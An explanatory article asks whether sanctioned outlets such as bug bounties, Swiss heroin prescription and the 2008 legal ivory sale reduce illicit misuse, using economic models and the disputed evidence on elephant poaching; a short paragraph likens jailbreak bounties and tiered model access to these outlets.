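# Do sanctioned outlets for a risky activity reduce its illicit misuse?

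## What a sanctioned outlet is and how it could change misuse

A sanctioned outlet is a lawful, supervised channel for an activity that is otherwise illegal, unavailable or dangerous. Examples include prizes for breaking into computer systems and clinics that supply heroin. Governments and companies often open outlets partly in the hope that people who would otherwise do the activity illegally will do it legally instead. Sometimes this works, but an outlet can also fail to change those people's behavior, or attract people who had never tried the activity.

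Switzerland's federal government runs a sanctioned outlet for hacking. Since July 2025 it has paid hackers who find security flaws in swiyu, part of its electronic identity system. According to the Swiss Federal Administration's *swiyu bug bounty programme now open to the public* (2026), invited hackers had earned rewards for 12 flaws by April 2026, when the government opened the programme to everyone. Without such permission, the same intrusion is a crime that carries up to three years in prison, according to *Bug bounty hunters*, by the telecoms firm Swisscom.

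Switzerland has also prescribed heroin since 1994. Meyer and Quinto (2025) count 22 licensed centres, which treated 1,801 patients in 2022. A patient must be an adult with at least two years of opioid addiction, two or more failed treatments, and physical, mental or social damage from the drug.

The hacker is paid for disclosing a flaw and may never have considered a crime, while the patient receives the drug, typically after years of buying it on the street. Illicit misuse means harmful use of the same activity or capability outside the outlet's rules. For swiyu, that would be stealing identity data through a flaw, and for the clinics it is injecting street heroin.

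### Three claims that people run together

Supporters of a sanctioned outlet may be claiming that it reduces the number of illicit acts, makes each one less harmful, or strengthens defences. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *bug bounty programme* page lists 1,140 reports from 61 hackers since August 2022, of which the centre accepted 713. These figures are decent evidence of stronger defence, but they don't measure how many people attacked Swiss government systems in the same years.

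In the game-theoretic model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), raising the bounty for finding serious software flaws makes attackers succeed less often but doesn't change how hard they try. The model treats the search for flaws as a race between ethical and malicious hackers and assumes that nobody changes sides. An attacker's effort depends on the expected loot, the cost of searching, the number of rivals and the chance that a serious flaw remains, but not on the bounty. A higher bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so they more often find the flaw first and the vendor can repair it.

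In the same model, a bounty also gives a vendor less reason to delay a release for further testing, so the vendor ships earlier, with more flaws. Those extra flaws make searching more worthwhile for attackers. In the model, a bounty can therefore improve the defenders' odds in the race while also drawing more effort from attackers. Gal-Or and colleagues restrict the early-release finding to their baseline model and to vendors able to process reports and ship repairs safely.

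Heroin treatment shows another reason to assess the claims separately. In 2012 the EU's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, reported "major reductions" in street heroin use among long-term users who received supervised heroin. But their mortality was about the same as that of patients on methadone, the standard substitute, and their risk of adverse events such as overdoses was higher. The treatment also didn't involve a flaw that anyone could repair.

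### Routes to a better or worse result

| Route | Direction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Better | People or demand move from the illicit activity to the outlet. |
| Protective effect | Better | Each illicit act does less harm, for instance because the owner has fixed the reported flaws. |
| Visibility | Better | The supervisor learns who is doing what, and can step in. |
| Growth effect | Worse | New people take up the activity because the outlet exists, and some go on to illicit misuse. |
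| Legitimation | Worse | The activity loses stigma or fear because part of it has become lawful, which is one cause of the growth effect. |
| Masquerading | Worse | Offenders pass off illicit activity as the lawful kind. |
| Leakage | Worse | The drug, tool or access passes from the outlet to people outside its intended users. |
| Displacement | Cancels gains | People whom the outlet refuses, or who lose a source, move to another source. |

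A sanctioned outlet usually affects misuse in several ways at once. In 2008 the body that governs international wildlife trade announced that China and Japan could buy 108 metric tons of ivory from African government stockpiles, in a one-time sale meant to undercut poachers. Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* describes an analysis by Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar, who estimate that illegal ivory production rose by about 66 percent afterwards. On their account, the sale satisfied some demand, but it also made ivory respectable to new customers and made it easier for smugglers to pass off illegal ivory as legal. They contrast it with crocodile farming, which nearly eliminated the illegal trade in skins because the farms could meet the demand. Nobody can farm elephants at that scale, so the customers attracted by the legal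 sale could turn only to the black market.

Reporting a flaw protects users only if someone repairs it and they install the repair. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe a growing backlog of unrepaired flaws as AI tools find them faster than people can fix them. Code for exploiting a flaw also keeps some black-market value after the repair comes out, because not all users install it, as Zrahia (2024) explains in *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*.

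An outlet that makes use more visible also tends to reveal leakage, since a supervisor who watches closely will catch people carrying things out. The Swiss heroin centres reported an average of 0.27 attempts per patient per month to remove a dose meant for use on site. Attempts varied widely between centres. Six of the 20 that answered the survey had seen none in the past month, while three patients at one centre accounted for about 90 attempts. Drug researchers call this removal of doses "diversion", which is close to the opposite of the sense used above.

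### Who might change their behaviour

An outlet could affect three groups of people: lawful users, who would not misuse the activity even without an outlet; undecided people, who might either misuse the activity or use the outlet instead; and committed bad actors, who want something the outlet will never offer, such as a ransom.

Many of an outlet's users may already be lawful. They can do a great deal for defence, but they have no illicit activity to give up. Many professional bug hunters seem to be in this group. In the survey behind *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017), none of the hunters who worked across many programmes reported having the option of selling flaws on black or grey markets. (Black markets serve criminals, while the grey market is legal but secretive and its buyers include government agencies.) This is weak evidence, because people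 have an obvious reason not to admit to having that option, but it is consistent with a workforce that was never going to turn to crime.

Committed bad actors are hard to draw away from misuse because a sanctioned outlet can seldom pay more than their other options. Park and Park note that hackers generally profit far more from exploiting or selling a flaw than from reporting it. An outlet can still make these people's attacks less damaging.

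Most of the diversion an outlet achieves therefore has to come from people who are undecided, and such people do exist. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, studied 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in Britain or the United States. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, recount that some had kept flaws to themselves for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for a stockpile of unreported flaws. The researcher called it "life-changing money" and debated the ethics of selling, but did not sell. Park and Park quote another who would probably report a flaw today but ten or fifteen years ago would have taken every dollar, "blood money or not", the difference being a mortgage and bills. A modest payment and a promise not to prosecute could plausibly persuade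 people like these to use the outlet.

Younger offenders supply a second kind of evidence. Britain's National Crime Agency says that many young people commit cyber offences without realising that they are breaking the law. Its Cyber Prevent scheme steers people towards courses, competitions and jobs that use the same skills. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) follows 1,041 people referred to the scheme, four-fifths of them under 18, and finds that six (0.58 percent) later had a proven offence under the Computer Misuse Act. That sounds impressive, but there was no comparison group and many such offences go undetected, and the agency makes no causal claim. A warning may also have done the work without any lawful alternative. One seller of attack tools told officers that a warning from the police would have made him stop, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters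 to get into cybercrime?*

The agency's staff think that offenders motivated by money need something different from what the scheme now provides. The figures support this only weakly. Of the 15 participants with an earlier fraud offence, six (40 percent) went on to commit another crime, compared with about 13 percent of the other participants.

A person with a long record is not a committed bad actor in this sense if they would accept what the outlet offers. Heroin patients are among the most entrenched users, yet they switch to the clinic because it supplies the drug they were buying. Because the undecided would also accept what an outlet offers, they are the group most exposed to the growth effect. BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reports the agency's finding that free, easy-to-use tools help young people slide into crime, and its view that mentors and positive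 opportunities could deter them. An outlet that gave this group powerful tools with little supervision could deter some of them from crime and draw others into it.

### Kinds of outlet

Some outlets admit anyone, while others admit only a screened group. A programme can switch between the two, as swiyu did when it dropped its invitation list. Screening limits how many newcomers an outlet can attract, but the people it turns away may go elsewhere.

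Outlets also differ in what they provide. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The dangerous knowledge goes to the defender, so there is little to leak, but the offer of permission and pay may still attract newcomers. A heroin clinic provides the drug itself, so leakage is a daily concern. A third type of outlet gives only permission, such as a company's public promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith. This promise costs almost nothing to offer, but it also gives an intruder who gets caught a ready excuse. Outlets often combine these features, and most bounties include legal permission along with the money.

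Outlets for AI follow the same pattern. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including working computer code. Its developer adds safeguards, meaning training that makes the model refuse certain requests and filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. A jailbreak bounty, which may be a standing offer or a contest, pays people who find and report jailbreaks, so it resembles the swiyu programme. Tiered access gives verified users more of a model's dangerous capability than the public gets, in graded levels. It is closer to the heroin clinic because users receive the capability itself.

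Open-weight models complicate both. Anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set during training) and run them on their own machines, outside the developer's control. Someone denied access under a tiered-access scheme can try an open-weight model instead, without anyone monitoring what they do with it.

### "They will do it anyway" and "permission spreads it"

Most arguments about outlets start from one of two intuitions. The first, which people who work inside outlets tend to hold, is that the dangerous activity will happen anyway, so it had better happen where someone can see it or learn from it. Arrouas, a bug hunter in the Swisscom article, says, "Cyber criminals will try to penetrate the systems either way." Many computer security experts reason similarly when they reject "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works.

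Others expect sanctioned outlets to encourage misuse, because permission changes what people want to do and what they dare to do. Critics of Swiss drug policy have argued that heroin prescription and similar measures make potential users think that drugs are harmless. Some conservationists make a similar argument about legal ivory sales. Software vendors say that publishing flaws helps attackers, and Park and Park observe that AI companies have begun to defend secrecy about their models on similar grounds. The vendors also have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy, so their argument warrants some suspicion, though it could still be right.

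Park and Park's model gives the first camp some theoretical support. In it, attackers are more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, provided that there are enough hackers and that bad hackers tend to gain more from success. Closed systems take more effort to examine, which deters the hackers with the least to gain, who are disproportionately the honest ones. But the model assumes a fixed mix of good and bad hackers, so it excludes the second camp's concern that openness creates new attackers.

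The first intuition could be right about committed bad actors and the second about people who have not yet started, and a single outlet can reach both groups. Hsiang once firmly believed that legalisation reduces crime. After the ivory study, he still thinks legalisation may be smart in some cases, "but in which cases is not as obvious".

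## Predicting whether an outlet will shrink or grow illicit activity

*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) combines diversion, legitimation and masquerading in one supply-and-demand model. The model suits outlets that sell or supply something. Bounties need a different model because they compete with crime by paying people.

### Legal sales and the black market

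Hsiang and Sekar treat the legal and illegal versions of a good as separate products with separate prices, even if they are physically identical. Buyers pay extra for halal meat or conflict-free diamonds because of where the goods come from, and they could value legality in the same way.

If a government sells a quantity Q legally, the people who buy it no longer need the illegal version, so black-market demand falls by Q at any given price. The black-market price drops and some suppliers cut back. But the lower price also attracts other buyers, so illegal output normally falls by less than Q.

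The size of the fall depends on two slopes. S is the number of extra units that illegal suppliers produce when the illegal price rises by one. D is the change in the number of units that buyers want, which is negative because they want less at a higher price. The change in illegal output is:

−Q × S/(S − D)

If S = 2, D = −3 and Q = 100, the illegal price falls by 20 and suppliers produce 40 fewer illegal units. Buyers want 100 fewer because of the legal sale but 60 more because of the lower price, a net drop of 40 that matches the drop in supply. Selling 100 legal units therefore removes 40 illegal ones. Hsiang and Sekar call this "competitive displacement", but here it is called diversion.

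Legal sales do not reduce illegal supply if illegal suppliers produce the same amount whatever the price (S = 0), but each legal unit removes one illegal unit if buyers want the same amount whatever the price (D = 0).

Now suppose the sale also reduces stigma, which adds 150 units of demand for the illegal version. Demand then rises by 50 overall instead of falling by 100, so the price rises by 10 and illegal output rises by 20. The formula gives the same answer, since 150 × S/(S − D) is 60, and subtracting the original 40-unit reduction leaves 20.

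Masquerading lowers smugglers' risk of getting caught and therefore their costs, so they supply more at any given price. Hsiang and Sekar cite a report that Chinese dealers sold legal ivory carvings but kept the official photo cards that came with them. The dealers used the cards to pass off carvings made from smuggled tusks as legal, and a market in the cards developed. According to *Illusion of Legality*, a report by the British security think tank RUSI, criminal groups in Colombia and Mexico can use breeding farms and wildlife sanctuaries in a similar way, although evidence is still limited.

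If masquerading adds A units to illegal supply at any given price, illegal output rises by A × (−D)/(S − D). With A = 100 and the same slopes, output rises by 60 units rather than 100 because the extra supply lowers the price and some suppliers drop out.

| What happens | Change in illegal price | Change in illegal output |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sale of 100 units, no other effect | −20 | −40 |
| Sale, plus 150 units of demand from legitimation | +10 | +20 |
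| Sale, plus 100 units of supply from masquerading | −40 | +20 |
| Sale, plus 150 units from legitimation and 50 from masquerading | 0 | +50 |

These figures show why prices are a poor test of an outlet. In the third row the illegal price falls by twice as much as in the first, yet illegal output rises. In the fourth row the price doesn't change, and output rises more than in any other row. Hsiang and Sekar note that several authors have wrongly treated a falling price as proof that legal supply was displacing illegal supply. In their model, only a rising price is conclusive, because it means that illegal output is rising too.

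With legitimation alone, a legal sale backfires if each legal unit creates more than one unit of new illegal demand, and the slopes of the supply and demand curves determine only how badly. The slopes matter much more once masquerading is involved, because the less suppliers respond to price, the less illegal output a legal sale removes and the more a given amount of masquerading adds.

Ivory seems to be a market of this kind. In *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching*, Do, Levchenko and colleagues (2018) estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of ivory increases poaching by only about 4 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the same price rise reduces the quantity buyers want by 10 percent. A legal sale of 100 units would then remove about 29 illegal units, while masquerading that added 100 units of supply would raise illegal output by about 71.

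Few illegal markets have an estimate like this. Do and colleagues needed 4,873 price records from 72 countries and surveys of elephant carcasses. Because poaching also affects the price of ivory, they had to isolate price changes that poaching had not caused. To do this, they used the price of gold, which people also hold as a store of value but poachers don't influence.

### Where the market model can mislead

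In the formula, all 100 legal units go to people who would otherwise have wanted illegal ones, which often overstates how much the outlet reduces illegal sales. Fischer (2003), in *The Complex Interaction of Markets For Endangered Species Products*, considers law-abiding consumers who may form a separate market that exists only when trade is legal. If half the legal units went to such consumers, the sale in the example would remove 20 illegal units instead of 40.

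In the model, legitimation and masquerading also grow in proportion to the amount sold. Hsiang and Sekar note that the size of a sale therefore can't change the direction of its effect, which counts against analysts who thought the 2008 ivory sale was too small to reduce poaching. But this conclusion depends on the assumption of proportionality. If stigma falls because a government has announced its approval, the extra demand might be much the same whether it sells 100 units or 200. With a fixed 150 units of new demand, doubling the sale to 200 would turn the rise of 20 into a fall of 20, so a sale could be too small to reduce poaching.

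Demand might not slope downwards. Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, argue that scarcity may make some wildlife products more desirable, because rarity signals exclusivity. If a high price itself attracted buyers, the demand slope D would be positive. With S = 2 and D = 1, a legal sale of 100 would cut illegal output by 200, because the lower price would also make the product less desirable. This is why it helps to find out why people want a product before using slopes from another market.

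The formula also leaves out time. Ivory doesn't spoil, so traders can store it and wait. Do and colleagues argue that storage absorbs the changes traders anticipate, and that only surprises move the price. A well-publicised one-time sale might therefore affect poaching before the sale or long afterwards. Legitimation may also last longer than diversion. A legal amulet satisfies its buyer once, but Hsiang and Sekar observe that other people see it for as long as the owner wears it.

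### Paying attackers to change sides

Zhou and Hui (2026), in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, model a firm with one undiscovered security flaw. The firm announces a reward for the first outsider to report it. The firm and the hackers then decide how much effort to put into finding it. A searcher's chance of being first is their effort divided by the sum of everybody's effort and a constant, which allows for the possibility that nobody finds the flaw.

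Hackers in the model differ only in how much misusing the flaw would be worth to them. Without a bounty, only those who value misuse highly enough search for the flaw, and they do so to attack. With a bounty, hackers who find the flaw report it if misuse is worth no more to them than the reward. Those who value misuse more than the reward still attack.

A bounty leads some people who would have attacked a firm to report flaws instead, so the firm pays them a reward rather than suffering a larger loss. Zhou and Hui call this benefit "attack diversion". The bounty also attracts people who previously had no reason to search for flaws. Their effort makes it harder for an attacker to find one first, a benefit Zhou and Hui call "protection delegation".

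The attackers who remain may nevertheless work harder. In one of Zhou and Hui's numerical examples, misuse is worth 210,000 to two hackers and 150,000 to another 20. An attack would cost the firm 210,000, and the reward is 150,000, just enough to win over the 20. Without a bounty, all 22 search in order to attack. The paper's formulas then give the following results if the bounty attracts no newcomers:

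- The firm reduces its own search effort by about 17 percent.
- Each of the two remaining attackers increases their effort by about 0.3 percent.
- The chance that somebody misuses the flaw falls from 71 percent to 58 percent.

The firm searches less partly because it now pays 150,000, instead of losing 210,000, if one of the 20 finds the flaw first. The 20 search a little harder than before, but the firm's reduction outweighs this, so the two remaining attackers face slightly less competition and search harder. Overall risk still falls because 20 of the 22 potential attackers now seek the bounty instead of attacking. If the bounty also attracts more than eight newcomers, the added competition makes the two attackers search less than they did without a bounty.

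Zhou and Hui prove that security improves whenever a bounty is worth offering for the firm. In this example, attackers increase their effort only slightly, while the firm reduces its own effort by much more. A manager who treats a bounty as a replacement for internal testing could cut testing further than the model's rational firm would, and lose the security benefit.

In the rival model by Gal-Or and colleagues, attackers' effort doesn't respond to the bounty. Their formula for winning the race assumes that a given increase in effort adds the same amount to a hacker's chance of winning however hard the others search, whereas in Zhou and Hui's formula the amount depends on the others' effort. Both teams chose their formulas partly because they are easy to solve, so the disagreement is weak evidence about real attackers.

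The growth effect can't do any harm in Zhou and Hui's model. Newcomers, by definition, value misuse at less than the reward, so they always report the flaws they find. The model also assumes that the value of misuse to each person stays fixed. It therefore leaves out the case that worries people who think permission spreads misuse, in which someone learns to find flaws by hunting bounties and later meets a criminal buyer.

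The model makes other simplifications:

- Everyone knows how much misuse is worth across the population of hackers, and what searching costs.
- All hackers are equally good at searching.
- The firm repairs a reported flaw immediately and at no cost.
- There is only one flaw and one size of reward.

If a firm offers everyone the same reward, one high enough to win over a serious attacker also goes to any newcomer who finds the flaw first. The firm may therefore set the reward lower and fail to divert some attackers, even though paying them would have cost less than the damage they could do. Zhou and Hui find that firms tend to pay less than would be best for society. A public subsidy for bounties can help, but it can backfire where the firm is good at finding its own flaws, because the subsidy leads it to search less. How hackers respond to larger rewards in practice is a separate, empirical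 question.

Motives other than money are hard to fit into this account. Gal-Or and colleagues add reputation to the bounty, so an ethical hacker who wants recognition will work for a smaller payment. One could likewise treat revenge or a political cause as a very high value placed on misuse. The mathematics would still work, but the firm would have no way to know that value, and perhaps no reward could match it.

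Legal permission can let attackers pose as honest testers. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* extends its basic model so that hackers face a legal risk when they search for bugs, and the firm can promise not to sue those who follow its rules. The promise encourages honest hackers. But a firm often sees only that an outsider has accessed its systems, so attackers may feel safer too. If their legal risk falls far enough, the promise can leave the firm worse off. The paper suggests protecting only testers who identify themselves, as Amazon does by requiring account information in test traffic.

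Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that if AI lowers attackers' search costs more than those of ethical hackers, the vendor needs to offer a higher bounty for severe flaws, and bounties work under a narrower range of conditions. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a firm with excellent AI tools of its own may still want a bounty if the main benefit is diverting hackers from attacking. Outsiders will still find some flaws first, and the reward affects whether they report or exploit them.

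### A simple count of illicit acts

Many outlets screen their users or give them access to something dangerous, and neither published model covers that well. The formula below is this reference's own simplification, and the numbers are invented:

Change in illicit acts = −dM + gN + kE

M is the number of illicit acts that would happen without the outlet over some period, such as a year, and d is the share of them that the outlet diverts. N is the number of newcomers who take up the activity because the outlet exists, whether or not they join it, and g is the average number of illicit acts per newcomer. E is the number of accounts the outlet admits, and k is the average number of illicit acts outsiders commit through each account, for instance with a stolen password. The three terms stand for diversion, the growth effect and leakage.

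Suppose M, the number of illicit acts without the outlet, is 1,000. The outlet diverts 5 percent of them, which prevents 50 acts. It also attracts 10,000 newcomers, who commit 0.3 illicit acts per hundred people, adding 30. It admits 5,000 accounts, and leakage leads to 0.2 acts per hundred accounts, adding 10. The total falls by 10, to 990.

Suppose the outlet also leads to repairs that cut the harm from each act by 10 percent. If each act originally did one unit of harm, total harm falls from 1,000 units to 891. Repairs alone would have reduced it to 900, so they account for nearly all of the improvement. Evaluators who measured only total harm might conclude that the outlet had turned people away from crime when it had hardly done so.

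If g is 0.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent, newcomers add 60 acts and the total rises to 1,020, but harm still falls to 918. The outlet has therefore failed if its purpose was to reduce offences. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* recommends that governments aim to minimise total harm and see reduced use as a principal means of doing so. By that standard, the outlet has succeeded.

The other routes from the first section also fit these terms. Someone the outlet turns away who then finds another illicit source doesn't count as diverted. Masquerading by existing offenders lowers d, and could make it negative if they commit more acts than before. Legitimation mostly increases N, but it could also raise g if newcomers start to see the illicit version as harmless.

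Drug researchers have used a similar breakdown for some time. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter written for a study of tobacco, calculates total harm by multiplying the harm from each use by the amount each person uses and the number of users. According to the chapter, these three may not be independent, because more people may start an activity and fewer may stop if it becomes safer. Its clearest example is car safety. Drivers of safer cars tend to speed more, yet a study of air bags found that they reduced deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 percent. However, deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars increased, which a figure for total harm would hide.

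This kind of reaction is more likely when the outlet makes the activity safer for the person doing it, as a heroin clinic does. Repairing a software flaw protects the victim and makes an attack less rewarding, so it gives attackers no obvious reason to do more. Defenders may relax instead, like the firm in Zhou and Hui's model that cuts its own testing. The 10 percent fall in harm should therefore be net of any such cutback and count only repairs that users have installed.

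### What a decision-maker has to estimate

| Quantity | Where an estimate could come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| M, existing illicit acts | Police records, victim reports, physical traces | Most offenders hide what they do |
| d, share diverted | Comparison with similar people or places without the outlet | Users may never have been going to offend |
| N, newcomers | Registrations, surveys of when and why people started | Some newcomers never contact the outlet |
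| g, illicit acts per newcomer | Long follow-up of people who started because of the outlet | The rate is tiny and the acts are hidden |
| E, admitted accounts | The outlet's own records | Little, if the records are good |
| k, acts by outsiders per account | Audits, monitoring, investigations of misuse | Detected cases understate the total |
| Change in harm per act | Repairs installed, losses or injuries per incident | Other causes may change harm at the same time |

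It would also help to know how much illegal supply and demand change with price when an outlet sells goods. The equivalent unknown for a bounty is how many potential attackers value misuse less than the reward.

The operator usually knows E and can at least partly count N. M and d are hard to estimate, but g is usually the least known. It can decide the result because it is multiplied by such a large number. In the example, the outlet reduces illicit acts only if g is below 0.4 percent. A follow-up of 1,000 newcomers would find about three acts on average if the true rate were 0.3 percent and six if it were 0.6 percent. Even at the lower rate, it would find six or more by chance about 8 percent of the time, assuming the acts are independent and all come to light. The National Crime Agency's follow-up of Cyber Prevent participants was about this size.

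A decision-maker who wants to reduce total harm can use a much rougher estimate. With the 10 percent benefit from repairs, total harm would rise above its original level only if g exceeded about 1.5 percent, or roughly 15 acts among 1,000 newcomers. If a follow-up detected most of the acts and found only three, a rate that high would be very unlikely.

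## Measuring the effect: the 2008 ivory sale and cannabis legalisation

Nobody can count illicit acts directly when the people responsible are hiding them. An evaluator has to find something the acts leave behind and see whether it changes when the outlet opens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a trace that offenders can't easily hide. Elephant poachers take the tusks but leave the carcass.
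2. Start recording it before the outlet opens, and preferably before anyone expects it to open, because people may react to the announcement.
3. Find a comparison group of similar people, places or goods that the outlet doesn't affect.
4. List the rival explanations, work out what else would have changed if each were true, and check.

An evaluator needs a comparison group because illicit activity rises and falls for many reasons. Suppose illicit use falls from 20 to 17 percent in a region that opens an outlet, and from 20 to 16 percent in a region that doesn't. The best estimate is that the outlet left use one point higher than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that use would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the outlet, which evaluators can partly check by comparing trends in earlier years.

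People who run outlets tend to have other figures, such as the number of participants or reports. The number of participants measures how popular the outlet is, and includes some people who were never going to offend. Reports are a measure of what participants found. Arrests and seizures may be better measures, but they also depend on how hard officials search and what they choose to record. In 2009 China began to include small personal items such as trinkets in the ivory seizures it reported, and its total rose by an average of 475 seizures a year, according to Hsiang and Sekar. Officers may also stop looking for an offence once an outlet makes part of the activity lawful.

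### The 2008 ivory sale

CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered species, banned international trade in African elephant ivory in 1989. Poaching slowed for several years but was rising again by the mid-1990s. Some southern African governments held stockpiles of tusks from elephants that had died naturally, and several analysts argued that selling the tusks would undercut poachers. In 1999 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sold ivory to Japan with CITES's approval.

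The effect of that sale on poaching is unknown because there were no systematic records from before it. Save the Elephants' *Can elephants survive a continued ivory trade ban*, an opinion piece in favour of legal trade, quotes an earlier finding that ivory businesspeople in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan thought the sale had little effect on demand. Their impressions are a poor substitute for earlier records, particularly since Japan bought the ivory.

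CITES agreed in 1997 to monitor the illegal killing of elephants, but the programme began work only in 2001, according to CITES's *Report on the Implementation of Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025). Rangers at sites across Africa and Asia record the carcasses they find and try to determine how each elephant died. The programme's main index, PIKE, is the proportion of dead elephants found that were killed illegally.

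Because PIKE is a ratio, it depends less on patrol effort than a simple count does. If a site doubles its patrols, rangers should find about twice as many poached elephants and about twice as many that died of other causes, so PIKE stays the same. But a drought that kills many elephants lowers PIKE even if poaching hasn't changed.

So the trace and the baseline were both in place when China asked to join Japan in a second sale. The CITES committee split six to six on China's request in 2007, so the request failed. CITES officials inspected China's controls in March 2008, and the committee approved China in July. The auctions took place in October and November, and the ivory reached Asia the following spring.

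Hsiang and Sekar analysed the sale as an event study, which looks for a sudden break in a series at the time of an event. Because the ivory market is global, there was no unaffected market to compare it with, so they used the years just before the sale as the comparison. This works only if traders didn't anticipate the decision and nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the same time. The tied vote in 2007 is decent evidence that China's approval was hard to predict.

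The analysis uses 562 annual observations from 77 sites in 38 countries between 2003 and 2013. Hsiang and Sekar subtract each site's average so that a site with permanently heavy poaching doesn't distort the result when it reports in only some years. They then fit one trend line before the sale and another after it, and measure the gap between the two lines at 2008.

PIKE averaged 0.34 before the sale, and the gap was 0.13. To turn this into a change in poaching, Hsiang and Sekar use the average number of other deaths found at each site, which was 13.57 in 2007 and 13.09 in 2008:

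Illegal deaths = other deaths × PIKE / (1 − PIKE)

The formula gives about 7.0 illegally killed elephants per site in 2007, when PIKE was 0.34, and 11.6 in 2008, when it was 0.47, a 66 percent increase. Models that use the number of illegal carcasses instead of PIKE give an increase of roughly 45 to 50 percent.

These central estimates have wide margins of error. The standard error on the 0.13 gap is about 0.05. Putting the ends of the 95 percent confidence interval through the same formula gives a rise in poaching of between about 7 percent and about 150 percent.

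The timing of the increase is also unclear because CITES publishes only annual figures. It declined to release monthly ones because of its agreements with the countries that collect them. The 2008 figure therefore includes six months before the July announcement. If poaching increased only after July, it must have increased by far more than 66 percent in the second half of the year. If it increased earlier, the announcement can't explain the whole increase, although traders may have expected the announcement after the March inspection.

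### Checking rival explanations

A sharp fall in natural deaths would have raised PIKE without any extra poaching, but Hsiang and Sekar find no abrupt or statistically significant fall in 2008.

The financial crisis is a more serious rival explanation because it happened in the same year. Chinese investors might have bought ivory as a safe store of value. Hsiang and Sekar reason that these investors should then have bought more of similar goods too, but Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds show no jump in 2008. The crisis might instead have pushed poor people into poaching, which should have affected other valuable animals. The available records for rhinos, tigers and leopards show no jump in 2008 either. Rhino poaching did surge, but only from 2009 in Kenya and 2010 in South Africa. Most of these records are plain counts of dead animals, so they are weaker evidence than the elephant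 data.

Hsiang and Sekar also examined 16 measures of wealth, trade, aid, investment and the Chinese presence in countries with elephants. Several of these measures, including imports from Japan and Japanese aid, jumped in 2008 in some statistical models. They discount these jumps because the graphs show either a one-year blip or no visible break. This is reasonable, but it relies on judgement, and the checks cannot rule out causes that were not measured.

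Seizures of smuggled ivory in African countries also rose, from an average of 4.8 per country per year before 2009 to 8.4 afterwards. Allowing for a trend, Hsiang and Sekar estimate an increase of 3.4 seizures, or 71 percent of the earlier average. They look for the change in 2009 rather than 2008 because tusks take time to reach ports, where officials make most seizures. A fake tusk that a journalist had fitted with a tracker travelled 592 miles in 53 days. However, carbon dating of ivory from 14 seizures suggests an average gap of about 19 months between an elephant's death and the seizure. If that is typical, much of the extra ivory should have been seized in 2010, so a rise in 2009 only roughly fits the timing of the 2008 sale.

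Like all seizure counts, the 71 percent figure is also affected by differences in how much countries intercept and how fully they report it. For this reason, CITES still warns against treating the raw number of seizures as a trend.

### The dispute over the result

Three critiques of the working paper appeared within months of its release in 2016. Fiona Underwood, a member of the monitoring programme's technical advisory group, reanalysed the data and found no jump. CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) called the paper "fundamentally flawed" and advised governments not to use it. Do, Levchenko and Ma published the third critique, *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, on a World Bank blog.

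The main disagreement is about how much each site should count. Suppose rangers find 100 carcasses a year at a large site, 50 of them killed illegally, and three at a small one. If the number killed illegally at the small site rises from one to two, its PIKE doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. The average PIKE of the two sites then rises from 0.42 to 0.58, which looks like a surge in poaching. If the carcasses from both sites are pooled, the illegal share rises only from 49.5 to 50.5 percent.

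The real sites are about this uneven. Do and colleagues count 24 sites that average fewer than three carcasses, while seven sites account for just over half of the illegally killed elephants in the data. When they split the sample, the jump appears only at the smaller sites. In Underwood's version, which gives more weight to observations with more carcasses, poaching rises steadily through 2008. This agrees with the monitoring programme's own analysis, in which poaching rises gradually from 2006 to a peak in 2011, apart from a brief dip in 2009.

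Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, object to weighting each year by that year's carcasses, because years of heavy poaching produce more carcasses and so have the most influence on the result. When they instead weight each site by its average count over the whole period, the jump is 0.128, almost the same as the original 0.129. On the split between small and large sites, McKenzie, in *Weekly links September 30*, quotes their reply that the World Bank post contained "a large number of statistical, coding, and inferential errors" and that the jump remains at large sites once these are corrected. Do and colleagues then responded.

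Pooling can mislead. Hsiang and Sekar attribute the 2009 dip largely to a drought that killed an extraordinary number of elephants at two Kenyan sites. More recent figures have the same problem. In 2023 rangers in Africa found 1,725 carcasses, of which 283 (16 percent) were illegal killings, yet CITES puts the continent's PIKE at 0.39. The gap is presumably largely due to sites with many natural deaths, which dominate the pooled total but not the CITES estimate. Ideally the weights would reflect each site's elephant population. CITES has tested a model of this kind but says it needs more work.

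The weighted result doesn't settle the question in Hsiang and Sekar's favour, though. They acknowledge in their 2019 revision that weighting substantially changes the trend before the sale, even if the jump stays the same size. With only five annual points before 2008, it is hard to distinguish a jump in 2008 from a climb that began in 2006.

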